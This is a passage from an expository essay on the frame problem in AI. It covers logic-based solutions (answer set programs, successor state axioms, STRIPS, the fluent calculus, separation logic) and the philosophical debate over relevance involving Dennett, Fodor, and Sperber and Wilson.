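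Answer set programming grew out of this discovery. A programmer writes facts and rules, and software called an answer set solver computes every stable set of conclusions they support. Here is Lifschitz's program for Alice and Bob, with Carol added and the predicates renamed, so that before(P) and after(P) mean that person P is in the room before and after the action:

```
before(alice).  -before(bob).  -before(carol).  enters(bob).
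after(P)  :- enters(P).
after(P)  :- before(P),  not -after(P).
-after(P) :- -before(P), not after(P).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a minus sign means "false". The word "not" is weaker and means only that the program doesn't derive what follows it. The first line contains the facts, and the second gives the effect of entering. The last two lines give the two forms of the frame default.

In *Logic Programming and Reasoning about Actions*, Baral and Gelfond give a test for whether a candidate set of conclusions is an answer set. They delete every rule that has a condition "not L" where L is in the candidate, then erase the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. If those rules now generate exactly the candidate, it is an answer set.

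Take the candidate in which Alice and Bob are in the room afterwards and Carol is outside.

| | Rule deleted | Rules that remain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Out afterwards if out before | In afterwards if in before | In, because Alice was in before |
| Bob | Out afterwards if out before | In afterwards if Bob entered; in afterwards if in before | In, because Bob entered |
| Carol | In afterwards if in before | In afterwards if Carol entered; out afterwards if out before | Out, because Carol was out before |

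The rule about entering also remains for Alice, but it has no effect because there is no fact that she entered. The results match the candidate, and no other candidate passes this test, so it is the only answer set.

The rule about entering only allows the program to derive "X is in the room" from "X entered". The earlier version, which used an implication instead of the rule, also led to the conclusion that Carol hadn't entered. This program derives nothing about whether she entered.

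The same change removes the unwanted shooting story. We write the effect of the shot as a one-way rule: if someone fires a loaded gun, Fred is dead afterwards. In a candidate where Fred survives, the gun must be unloaded after the wait, and some rule has to generate that conclusion. The only rule that could is the default that an unloaded gun stays unloaded, but the gun was loaded when the wait began, so the candidate fails the test. Baral and Gelfond call this approach a "simple solution" for a broad class of changing domains and note that it avoids the unintended models that appeared with circumscription.

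It also worked outside toy examples. The RCS Advisor was a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its Reaction Control System had failed. One of its rules was a frame default under which a wire keeps its signal unless the program derives a different one.

### Indirect effects

Successor state axioms come from effect axioms, so they work best when somebody can state each effect of each action directly. In many devices, however, an action has one direct effect and the rest follow from how the parts are connected.

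McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, works through an example from a power plant, where a pump fills a container called a header with water. One constraint is that if the power supply and the pump both work and the pump is on, then water is entering the header. At the start, both work, the pump is off and no water is entering. Then someone turns on the pump.

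The pump is now on, so something else has to change to satisfy the constraint. Water could start to enter the header, but the power supply could also fail or the pump could break, with no water entering. Each outcome involves just one extra change, so a logic that minimises change allows all three.

McIlraith's solution uses the direction of the constraint's arrow. The power supply and the pump are on the left and the water is on the right, so the constraint can explain a change in the water but not a failure in the equipment. The equipment can fail only through an action that the effect axioms connect with failure, such as a power cut or the pump burning out.

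A program can then build the constraint into the successor state axiom for the water. With s′ for result(a, s), and leaving out a second way of filling the header by hand, the axiom amounts to this:

water(s′) ↔ (on(pump, s′) ∧ works(pump, s′) ∧ works(power, s′)) ∨ (water(s) ∧ a ≠ stop_siphon)

(The last part is there because once the water starts flowing, a siphon keeps it flowing until someone stops the siphon.) The three conditions about s′ have their own successor state axioms, so the program can replace them with conditions on the earlier situation and the action. For example, the pump is on in s′ if the action turned it on, or if it was on before and the action didn't turn it off. Turning on the pump is neither a power cut nor a burnout, so the power supply and the pump still work, and water must be entering the header.

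The "sometimes" in McIlraith's title echoes the title of Reiter's 1991 paper. These replacements must eventually end, so the constraints can't be circular. This rules out two meshed gears, each of which turns if the other does.

Answer set programs can express indirect effects more directly, and Lifschitz gives this as the reason the RCS Advisor used the frame default. Its designers could write that flipping a switch changes its position, and let the rules about the device determine the other effects.

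The cup and spoon need the same treatment. We write a one-way rule that if the spoon is in the cup and the cup is somewhere, then the spoon is there too, and another rule that nothing is in two places at once. After the robot puts the cup in the sink, the spoon is still in the cup by default, because no rule takes it out. The one-way rule then puts the spoon in the sink, and since it can't be in two places, this blocks the default that would have left it in the cupboard. The program can't start from the default that the spoon stayed in the cupboard and infer that it fell out of the cup, because the rule doesn't work in that direction.

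### Simultaneous, uncertain and continuous changes

Schubert's proof relies on the robot doing only one thing at a time. If the robot can drop B while walking, the fact that it walked no longer implies that it still has B. Schubert fixes this by treating simultaneous actions as one action with parts, and by changing the axiom so that a robot stops holding an object only if one of the parts was putting it down or dropping it.

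Uncertain outcomes are a problem for successor state axioms because the "if and only if" in each axiom fixes the value of the fluent. Brachman and Levesque state that the solution depends on actions having deterministic effects. No condition on the situation before a coin toss determines whether the coin lands heads. An answer set program can instead have two answer sets, one with heads and one with tails.

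The law of inertia does not hold for continuous change. After someone turns on a bath tap, the water keeps rising without further action. The event calculus, a formalism that places events on a timeline, lets a programmer release a fluent from inertia. The water level then follows a formula, such as a rise of two centimetres a minute, until an event stops it. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (2026) combines this method with answer set programs that can handle linear constraints on numbers, so researchers are still improving this part of the solution.

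### The assumption of a complete list

The step from the effect axioms to explanation closure assumes that the listed ways for a fluent to change are the only ways, and no logical rule justifies it. Schubert's title restricts the method to "worlds with fully specified actions", and Schubert calls the closure axiom for breakage essentially a fact about the domain. McIlraith admits that the solution to the pump case at first rests on "an informal appeal to a completeness assumption", then shows that a version of circumscription which minimises some changes before others gives the same axioms. If there are no indirect effects, it gives Reiter's axioms. The proof makes the assumption precise, but someone must still know enough about pumps to tell whether the list of causes is complete.

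If the list has a gap, the program can prove something false. In the telephone call example, suppose the designer has listed selling a telephone and giving it away as the only ways to stop having one. While p is looking up the number, a neighbour borrows the telephone. The program still proves from the successor state axiom that p has it. If someone then tells the program that the telephone is gone, its premises contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

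The frame default would lead to the same mistake at first. But when the program learns that the telephone is gone, the default no longer applies, and the program drops that conclusion and keeps the others. An incomplete list therefore does less harm with the default, but the default is also more likely to lead to unjustified confidence, as with the dropped vase.

Plaisted (2018), in *A Hierarchical Situation Calculus*, objects that Reiter's method requires the designer to consider every action that can affect a fluent, even if a plan will use only a few. Knowledge of all these actions, Plaisted adds, "may not even be available". Plaisted suggests limiting the axioms to a chosen set of actions. This helps if no action outside the set will happen, which is another completeness assumption.

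Plaisted's own method divides the world into parts. A telephone call between two places can affect only facts about those places, so a single axiom is enough to establish that facts about everywhere else stay the same. If none of 100 actions can affect any of 500 fluents, the method needs 602 short axioms to derive all 50,000 frame axioms. But the designer still has to know where the boundaries between parts are, and to write frame axioms for actions and fluents within the same part. Schubert identified a similar limit in 1990: there is no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents.

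### Whether the narrow problem is solved

Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the subject, considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". He sets a demanding standard, requiring a full solution to handle indirect effects, simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and continuous change. Lifschitz considers the frame default "fully exonerated" by 2001. In *Representing Actions in Logic-Based Languages*, a doctoral thesis that Lifschitz supervised, Yang (2014) states without qualification that the frame problem "has been solved".

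Shanahan and Lifschitz both helped build the solutions, so they aren't neutral judges. Still, their verdict seems right for the problem McCarthy and Hayes described, which was how to avoid listing what each action leaves unchanged. A designer can now add an action by writing down only its preconditions and the few things it changes.

Plaisted's other complaints are mostly about convenience. For example, to prove that a fact survives an action, a program using Reiter's axioms has to check that the action isn't one of those that could have ended it, whereas a frame axiom gives the answer in one step. That is a reason to prefer another method in some domains, but it doesn't show that Reiter's fails. The objection about unavailable knowledge is more serious because it applies to any open world, where nobody can list all the ways a fluent might change.

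### Getting the list from a language model

Recent systems use language models to supply some of this knowledge. In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) give a language model a puzzle in English and ask it to write down the relevant common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that crossing a river changes where the boat is. The model then translates this into a formal language for describing actions, and a solver does the reasoning. Ishay and Lee use a model for the first step because listing such knowledge by hand is "tedious and prone to omissions".

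They tested the system on McCarthy's variations of the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river, for example one where only one missionary and one cannibal can row. It solved seven by itself. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, also solved seven, without a solver. The formal version's main advantage was that people could repair it. An average of 3.1 manual corrections to the rules fixed each of the remaining puzzles, whereas the standalone models generally didn't reach a correct answer even after people pointed out their mistakes. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what such a system could do now.

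The solver guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the rules. If the model leaves out a way for something to change, the solver will infer that the thing stays the same, as it would if a human had written the rules with the same omission.

*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) combines a language model with learned rules and a simple event calculus. In one of its examples, John picks up a football and drops it at time 6. He starts carrying the football when he picks it up and stops when he drops it, and the law of inertia implies that he is still carrying it in between.

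*ProRAC* uses a language model instead of a solver. For each action, the model receives the current state and a plain-English description of preconditions and effects, and must return the new state of every object. The 2024 models in its experiments sometimes changed objects unrelated to the action. A solver with an inertia rule would change an object only if some rule required it.

In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a language model predicts what an agent will observe after its next action. Its prompt can include a section headed "Frame Axioms and Persistence Rules", with an instruction not to predict any change the rules exclude. The system derives these rules from mismatches between earlier predictions and what happened, and ranks them by the evidence for each. McCarthy and Hayes found their two frame axioms in much the same way, after a proof failed.

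## The view that working programs avoid the problem

The logicians wanted a program to be able to prove that something had stayed the same, but many programmers never needed such a proof. Their programs kept a record of the world, changed the entries that an action affected, and left the rest alone.

Drew McDermott, who helped discover the Yale shooting problem, defended this practice in a 1987 chapter called "We've Been Framed: Or, Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". He called it the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most symbolic AI programs use some variant of it. McCarthy quotes McDermott as describing the frame problem as "mainly a problem for the logicist approach". McDermott added that people who build AI programs often didn't know about it.

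### How STRIPS updates its record

The best-known example is STRIPS, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed it in response to an earlier system by Cordell Green, which found plans by proving theorems, much as McCarthy and Hayes had imagined. Green's system needed frame axioms, such as the axiom that objects stay put when the robot moves. After every move, it might have to prove again that a box was still in place.

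STRIPS uses a theorem prover only within a single state of the world, to check whether the robot can perform an action there and whether it has reached its goal. It moves from one state to the next without the prover. Each action has a precondition, a "delete list" of facts that may stop being true, and an "add list" of facts that become true. STRIPS keeps every fact that isn't on the delete list.

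In this style, the description of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard could be:

- Precondition: at(robot, cupboard), at(cup, cupboard), empty(hand)
- Delete list: at(cup, cupboard), empty(hand)
- Add list: at(cup, hand)

| Record before | What the program does | Record after |
|---|---|---|
| at(cup, cupboard) | Deletes it | |
| empty(hand) | Deletes it | |
| | Adds a fact | at(cup, hand) |
| at(robot, cupboard) | Nothing | at(robot, cupboard) |
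| at(teapot, table) | Nothing | at(teapot, table) |
| colour(teapot, brown) | Nothing | colour(teapot, brown) |

The update consists of two deletions and one addition, none of which involves the teapot. If the record held another 10,000 facts about the kitchen, the update would still have three steps.

The program doesn't even copy the unchanged facts. In the journal version of *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) explain that the program keeps all facts in one shared memory and stores each new state as two short lists of differences from the initial one. This saves space only if most facts remain true after most actions, which they considered certain for their robot because most of its facts were about rooms, walls and doors.

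In one STRIPS example, the robot is at place a, three boxes are at b, c and d, and the goal is to bring the boxes together. STRIPS finds a four-step plan: go to c, push the second box to b, go to d, and push the third box to b. The plan works only if the first box stays at b throughout. STRIPS does not check whether it does, but the entry for the first box is still there when the program checks the goal. Green's system had failed to solve this version, although it had solved a simpler one that needed only two actions.

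### Describing persistence and computing it

*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) divides the frame problem into the effort of specifying what actions don't change (the representational frame problem) and the effort of computing what stays unchanged (the inferential frame problem).

In Thielscher's murder mystery example, a nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. The tea wasn't poisoned beforehand, so the milk must have been. To show that the drink killed the aunt, a program first has to show that she was still alive after the nephew poured the milk. A successor state axiom can show this without a frame axiom about pouring milk, so the representational problem is solved.

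But the program had to apply an axiom just to carry one fact past one action. It would need to apply another to show that the nephew is still alive, and so on for every other fact at every step. With 500 fluents and 1,000 actions, carrying everything forward takes 500,000 applications. If each action changes five fluents, STRIPS changes only about 5,000 entries.

A proof rarely needs every fact, and some facts can be handled in groups, as McCarthy argued in reply to McDermott's complaint about long proofs of persistence.

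Thielscher describes another way to save work, which is to write one axiom for each action instead of one for each fluent:

holds(f, result(a, s)) ↔ (a makes f true in s) ∨ (holds(f, s) ∧ ¬(a makes f false in s))

Here f can be any fluent. If a single formula lists everything that is true in s, the program can substitute that list into the axiom and get the complete list for the next situation in one step. This is close to STRIPS with the add and delete lists written as logic.

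The shortcut works only if the starting list is complete, so that anything missing from it is false. According to Thielscher, STRIPS is also limited to problems where an agent can get complete information about the state of the world. Thielscher's own formalism, the fluent calculus, removes this restriction by treating a state as a single object made of parts. The start of the murder story is:

alive(nephew) ∘ alive(aunt) ∘ z

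The symbol ∘ joins facts, and z stands for everything else that is true. The program's only information about z is that it doesn't include the tea being poisoned. An update can change the named facts and carry z forward as a unit. So by 1999 logic-based programs could also leave unaffected facts alone, and efficient updating was no longer a reason to abandon logic.

### The spoon in the cup

The spoon in the cup is a problem here too. Suppose the record also includes in(spoon, cup) and at(spoon, cupboard). Neither of the action's lists mentions the spoon, so after the robot takes the cup, the record still includes at(spoon, cupboard), even though the spoon has moved with the cup.

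Dennett's main objection to STRIPS in *Cognitive Wheels* is that an action can have effects its description leaves out. He borrows a remark from the ecologist Garrett Hardin that you don't do just one thing. In Dennett's example, someone makes a turkey sandwich and carries the plate to a table. The description of the action doesn't mention the turkey, so in the program's record the turkey is still in the kitchen.

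Fikes and Nilsson had dealt with part of this difficulty. If STRIPS infers from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, it stores that conclusion with the facts that support it. When an action deletes one of those facts, STRIPS removes the conclusion too. A designer could handle the spoon the same way, by recording only that it is in the cup and letting the program infer its location from the cup's.

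That works if the designer has thought of spoons. Dennett grants that patches like this can fix particular problems, but only by creating new ones. For example, a rule that whatever is on a plate travels with it gives the wrong answer for a fly that takes off when the plate is moved.

McCarthy makes a more general criticism in notes headed *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He argues that programs like STRIPS work because someone has debugged their collection of facts for a limited domain. Adding a *true* fact to such a program can make it start drawing false conclusions. In the spoon example, taking the cup does no harm if the program has no record of the spoon's location. But if somebody adds the true fact that the spoon is in the cupboard, taking the cup makes that fact false, and the program still holds it.

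McCarthy's 1987 draft identifies another drawback of STRIPS, which is that it can express only facts about a single situation and so can't compare two. It can't represent, for instance, that the cupboard is emptier than it was this morning.

McDermott responded to worries about overlooked consequences by saying that people overlook them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of novice chess players, who can see the whole board and still miss what a move will lead to. Dennett agrees that people are poor planners. Someone can think through every stage of moving a piano and still run into a foreseeable obstacle. He suggests that people avoid disaster partly by remembering other people's mistakes and partly by checking their progress often.

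The reply does show that nobody should expect a program to foresee every side effect. It is less convincing as a defence of the sleeping dog strategy, because the program's mistakes aren't much like a person's. Someone who takes down a cup with a spoon in it will probably hear the spoon rattle, and won't go back to the cupboard to look for it. With only the record above, a robot that needed the spoon might do just that. People recover because they notice things as they act, and a planner that works only from its record can't do this. (The Stanford robot did have separate software for monitoring how its plans were going.)

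### Hayes's complaint

By this time, people were also arguing about what the frame problem was. Dennett acknowledged that McCarthy and Hayes had meant something narrower, and used Hayes's phrase "the whole pudding" for the broader problem of how to plan in real time. He kept the old name for the broad problem because he thought a solution to the narrow one might only move a deeper difficulty elsewhere.

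*Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) lists some of the questions that philosophers were asking. Dennett asked how an agent ignores information that is obviously irrelevant to its goals, and John Haugeland asked how it keeps track of important side effects without constantly checking for them. Hayes and McDermott both protested that these questions had no connection with the original problem. Hayes said that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", a remark that *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) quotes.

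McCarthy also wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem. In the 1985 notes, he recommended McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the wider one, and he agreed with McDermott that non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow one. Hanks and McDermott published the shooting example a year later.

Hayes had a point about the name "frame problem". The difficulty in the 1969 paper was having to list non-effects, and STRIPS avoids this without any theory of relevance. But Haugeland's question isn't as remote as Hayes and McDermott claimed. It is the same question as the one about the spoon, and anyone who writes a delete list has to answer it.

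### A rule that proves the rest is unchanged

STRIPS *assumes* that an action leaves the unlisted facts alone. In one area, the verification of software, researchers can prove it.

A proof that a program works often depends on certain memory cells keeping their contents while the program changes others. *Separation Logic* (Reynolds, 2002) describes a logic for such proofs. Its basic statement, {p} c {q}, means that if p is true before command c runs, c won't try to use memory that isn't available to it, and q will be true if c finishes.

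An older rule let people add any unaffected fact r to both sides:

from {p} c {q}, infer {p ∧ r} c {q ∧ r}

The rule required only that c not modify any variable that appears in r, which is too weak. Suppose c puts the number 4 in the cell with address x, and r is the fact that the cell with address y contains 3. The command doesn't modify the variable y, so by the rule r is still true afterwards. But if x and y are the same address, that cell now contains 4. As with the cup and the spoon, changing one thing has changed another through a connection that the description left out.

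Peter O'Hearn's solution was the frame rule:

from {p} c {q}, infer {p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r}

Again, c must not modify any variable that occurs free in r. The difference is the symbol ∗, which means "and separately". The statement p ∗ r is true if the memory can be split into two parts with no cell in common, one where p is true and one where r is true. If x and y are the same address, no such split exists, so the rule can't lead to the false conclusion.

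Reynolds gives a short argument that the rule is sound. Suppose the memory is split into a part where p is true and a part where r is true. Since {p} c {q} holds, c can run on the first part alone without accessing a cell outside it. So when c runs on the whole memory, it does the same thing to the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Afterwards q is true of the first part, and r is still true of the second because neither its cells nor the variables in r have changed.

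The argument depends on how computer memory works. Every cell has its own address, and the definition of the programming language fixes which cells each command can affect. A kitchen has no comparable definition of which objects an action can affect, so someone has to find out whether the spoon is separate from the cup.

O'Hearn's review article *Separation Logic* (2019) explains that the "frame rule" is named in homage to the frame problem in AI. One of its examples is a program that deletes a tree-shaped data structure, first the left branch, then the right branch, then the root. The proof requires the right branch to be intact after the left one is deleted. The frame rule lets the program's specification describe only the tree it deletes, whereas otherwise it would also need some version of frame axioms for everything else.

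Engineers at Facebook ran Infer, a tool based on this logic, on millions of lines of code that changed thousands of times a day. For each change, Infer computed roughly which part of memory the new code needed and used the frame rule to leave the rest out of its analysis. In 2019 O'Hearn reported that each month it was catching thousands of bugs before the code reached users.

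## The view that the real problem is finding what is relevant

STRIPS left almost everything in its record alone, which made it fast but also made it miss the spoon in the cup. Some philosophers thought the real frame problem was how an agent can ignore nearly everything it knows and still notice the few facts that matter to what it is doing, when it has no time to search all its knowledge for them. Dennett made this version famous with a story about robots. Jerry Fodor used it to argue that the most interesting parts of human thinking probably aren't computation.

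### Three robots and a bomb

*Cognitive Wheels* opens with a robot called R1, which learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, works out that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't realise that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

The designers in Dennett's story then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes.

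The designers' last robot, R2D1, can also label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers yell at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications and adding each one it finds to a list of things to ignore, and then the bomb goes off.

Like the planner with the spoon, R1 fails because it never uses a crucial fact it has in memory. R1D1 might eventually have considered the bomb, but any set of facts has endless consequences, and almost all of them are useless. For example, if the wagon has four wheels, it has fewer than five, fewer than six, and so on. R2D1 can tell useful consequences from useless ones, but it fails because it checks them one at a time.

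A rule for ignoring things can't work like that. To label an implication irrelevant, R2D1 has to deduce it and compare it with the task, so it does all of R1D1's work and the comparisons too. Even checking only existing beliefs would soon take too long. A robot with a million beliefs that could check a million items a second would need one second to check them all individually. But some facts matter only in combination, such as the bomb's being on the wagon and the wagon's being about to move. A million beliefs make about 500 billion pairs, which would take nearly six days to check, and checking every group of three would take more than 5,000 years.

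Adding rules about relevance to a classical logic doesn't help. Dennett quotes Minsky's point that such a system is monotonic, so it would go on producing the useless theorems. If a designer adds an axiom that wall colours are irrelevant, the robot can still prove that the walls keep their colour, and can now also prove that this is irrelevant. Non-monotonic logics don't obviously save any time, since checking one of Reiter's defaults against the program's beliefs could mean going through all of them again.

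Better knowledge wouldn't save R1D1. Dennett asks us to imagine that it has the exact probability of every effect its action could have. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the belief about the bomb. Dennett uses this case to separate the frame problem from the problem of induction, which is about what our experience entitles us to believe. An agent could solve the problem of induction completely and still fail to think of the right belief in time.

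Dennett wanted a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". Two systems of the time, Minsky's frames and Roger Schank's scripts, did this by relying on stereotypes. A program with a restaurant script can attend to the menu and the bill and never consider the wallpaper. Dennett granted that such programs often behave quite naturally. But he thought that a designer who writes a script has already decided what is relevant, and that when something happens outside the script, the program behaves like an insect stuck in a fixed routine.

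### Fodor's argument

Fodor came to the problem from a theory of how the mind is organised. He thought that perception is carried out by modules, which *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares to special-purpose computers with their own databases. A module is "informationally encapsulated", meaning that it can use its database and current sensory input but not the rest of what the person knows.

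Fodor's simplest example is a reflex. If an old friend suddenly jabs a finger towards your eye, you'll blink even if you are certain that this friend would never hurt you, because the reflex can't use what you know about your friend. Vision is much more sophisticated than a reflex, but Fodor thought it was limited in the same way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. He thought this limit was useful, since an animal that sees what it expects or hopes to see won't live long.

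When we decide what to believe, by contrast, we may draw on anything we know. Fodor called processes like this "informationally unencapsulated". Chow (2013) gives an example in which the result of tonight's football game bears on whether there is beer in your friend's fridge. The two seem unrelated, but the result matters a good deal if your friend's favourite team was playing and your friend drinks too much whenever it wins.

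Fodor developed his argument over several books. In outline, it is:

1. When people decide what to believe, anything they know may turn out to be relevant.
2. Whether something is relevant depends on what else they believe, and in the extreme case on all of it.
3. A classical computation responds only to the form of the particular representations it is working on.
4. So it could take account of relevance only by going through the whole body of belief, which is far too large to search.
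5. So classical computation can't explain how people decide what to believe.

The football example supports the first two premises. Two people can store the belief that the home team won in exactly the same words, although it is relevant to the beer for only one of them, so the sentence alone doesn't show whether the belief is relevant. Fodor made the same point about simplicity and conservatism, two other qualities people look for in a belief. A conservative belief requires little revision of what we already think, so we can't judge how conservative it is by looking at it alone.

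The third premise comes from the classical idea of a computer as a machine that manipulates symbols by their shape. A program can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" by dropping everything after the first clause. The inference doesn't depend on any other information the program has stored.

These three premises alone don't rule out a computational explanation. A program could, in principle, join all its beliefs into one enormous sentence, and relevance would then depend on the form of that sentence. The fourth step is needed to exclude this possibility. In a passage quoted in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005), Fodor imagines someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. He says that everything the person believes is "vastly too large a space to have to search", for this question or any other.

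Fodor called the resulting difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and he saw the frame problem as the same problem from an engineer's perspective. A module can stop once it has searched its database, but a process that may draw on anything has no such stopping point, because the next fact might always be relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the difficulty as how a robot could ever determine that it had revised all the beliefs it needed to.

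Fodor concluded that cognitive science could explain modules, but that nobody had any idea how the rest of the mind works. He dismissed scripts and frames as "jumped-up habits" because they leave out the ability to connect things from quite different areas of life.

### Fast indexing

Shanahan and Baars challenge the fourth step, and begin by asking what makes the search infeasible. The objection must be that people have too many beliefs, since the problem can't be that thinking involves logical deduction. No procedure can determine in every case whether a sentence follows from others in first-order logic, but that would be just as much of a problem for a module that made such deductions, and Fodor thought modules were feasible.

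But a large collection isn't necessarily slow to search. If a program keeps a billion entries in sorted order, each comparison can rule out half of those that remain, so it can find any entry in about 30 comparisons. Doubling the collection adds only one more. Search engines also use indexes, which let them find every page containing two given words, out of billions, in a fraction of a second.

Shanahan's own article in the Stanford Encyclopedia includes a reply. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but only after someone has typed in those words. Fodor was asking how a mind could work out that, of all things, it needed to look up bananas and mandolins.

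The rejoinder is right, but an index can do more than it implies. R1 would have avoided disaster by looking up everything it knew about the wagon, including the fact that the bomb was on it. An index can also find the connection in the football example. Looking up your friend and beer brings up the belief that your friend drinks too much when the team wins. That belief mentions the team, and looking up the team brings up tonight's result. The search takes two steps and skips most of what you know.

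This works because each belief shares a term with the next. Without a chain of shared terms, the index can't lead to the relevant belief. Shanahan and Baars mention a harder case, in which a relevant conclusion follows from several beliefs but none of them suggests it. They set this case aside because people often miss such conclusions too. An index can also return far too much, such as everything you have ever learned about your friend. Something then has to rank the results, which requires judging their relevance. So indexing answers Fodor's claim that the space is too large to search, but it doesn't explain how the search is directed.

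### Getting by on part of the evidence

Another reply is that people don't do what Fodor says they do. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) imagine that you have invited Granny to dinner. You decide on osso bucco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food, loves a restaurant that specialises in it, and has complained that you always serve her kedgeree. This seems reasonable, but after all these years you know much more about her tastes, including that she once said you can't get good veal any more, and you didn't consider any of it.

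Sperber and Wilson add that if rationality required considering all the relevant evidence, it's hard to see why it should stop at what is in your own memory, since libraries and other people's heads contain more. Nobody consults all of that before choosing a main course, or would want to. Sperber and Wilson conclude that we are not rational in Fodor's sense.

Other critics have also blamed Fodor's standard of rationality. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a dissertation, argues that his case rests on a norm that nobody could satisfy, which led him to describe the mind falsely. *So How Does the Mind Work*, a reply by the psychologist Steven Pinker, objects that Fodor models thinking on what the whole scientific community has achieved over millennia, which is very different from ordinary common sense. Fodor did rely on this comparison in the précis, where he describes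 scientific discovery as ordinary thinking on a larger scale.

These criticisms draw on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which judges reasoning by what an agent can achieve with limited time and computing power. McDermott makes a similar point when he reminds us that people overlook consequences too. But while our limits explain why we sometimes miss relevant facts, Fodor wanted to know why we so often find them. For example, our limits don't explain why you remembered that Granny likes Italian food rather than her shoe size.

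Sperber and Wilson do have an account of this. They define the relevance of a piece of information by its benefits and costs to the person who processes it. The benefit is the new or revised beliefs that result, and the cost is the mental effort. Suppose you have a ticket in a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000, and you hear one of these:

- You have won $500.
- You have won $10, $500 or $1,000.
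- Exactly one of these two statements is true: you have not won $500; the square root of 2207 is not 49.

The first is more relevant than the second because it implies the second and more, for no extra effort. You learn the same thing from the first and third. (The square root of 2207 isn't 49, so the other statement must be false, and you have won $500.) But the third takes much more work, so it is less relevant.

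The mind can't calculate the relevance of every possible thought, since that would take more effort than it saved. Sperber and Wilson suggest that it starts with whatever is easiest to notice and whatever comes most readily to mind. This method can work because what comes easily is often useful. People have evolved to notice sudden noises and moving objects, and seeing a snake brings to mind what they know about snakes. Memory also tends to store together things that are likely to be useful together.

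They point out that people always have several lines of thought competing for attention, and that Hamlet's problem, not knowing when to stop thinking, arises because he has only one. In an ordinary mind, a line of thought gets more effort while it is producing results and less once it stops, until something else takes over. To do this, the mind only has to respond to whether things are getting better or worse, without representing how relevant anything is.

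*A case for the Cognitive principle of relevance*, a post by Cognition and Culture, raises the problem of how the mind can know which of two inferences will have the greater effect before it has made them. On Sperber and Wilson's account, it doesn't know, so it starts with the easier one and sees what happens. They accept that such a mind would spend too long on some useless thoughts and give up too early on some with great hidden potential, and they think people really are like this.

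Fodor had two objections to heuristics in general, which are methods that usually work but are not guaranteed to. One was that choosing the right heuristic is itself a problem about relevance, so the thinker needs another heuristic to choose it, and so on forever. Chow replies that the thinker doesn't have to choose, because a few features of a situation can trigger a heuristic automatically, or it may be built into how the mind works. For example, a robot could be built to check what is resting on anything it is about to move. That check would have saved R1 and would also handle the spoon case.

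The other objection is harder to answer. A heuristic is useful only if it picks out things that are in fact relevant, and so far its designer has done all the work of ensuring that it does. Someone who gives a robot the habit of checking for loads has already worked out that loads matter. Chow makes this point against people who cite successful AI programs as evidence that heuristics solve the problem. To explain human heuristics, Sperber and Wilson can appeal to evolution and learning instead of a designer. That is the right kind of answer, but their account is mostly a sketch. It works best for snakes and sudden noises, which have mattered to people for a long time, and less well for a football result and a fridge.

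### Many processes at once

Shanahan and Baars think that Dennett's robots have misled people. R2D1 goes through a long list one item at a time, and they call its design "absurd". They see the same picture in Fodor, who seems to imagine one central process that must decide what to look at and when. They propose dividing the work among many processes running in parallel.

Their model comes from Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of consciousness. Thousands of specialist processes work in parallel, each on its own kind of information. They compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts whatever gets in to all the other processes, and these may then respond to it. The workspace holds one thing after another, which on this theory is why conscious thought seems to come in a single stream.

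Suppose someone looks at an inkblot and sees an elephant. A central process might check the inkblot against a list of shapes one at a time, first a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In the workspace model, one specialist process constantly checks for elephant shapes. An inkblot that resembles an elephant activates it, its result wins the competition, and the rest of the mind can then use that result. No process has to select elephants as a possibility and then test whether they are relevant.

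Fodor's favourite example of unencapsulated thinking was analogy, in which something we know about one subject helps with a quite different one. The hard part is finding a useful comparison among everything in memory. Shanahan and Baars look at several computer models of this, including ARCS, whose worst-case time on an ordinary serial computer grows with n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored cases and m is the size of the largest one. Storing ten times as many cases would therefore make the worst case take 100 times as long.

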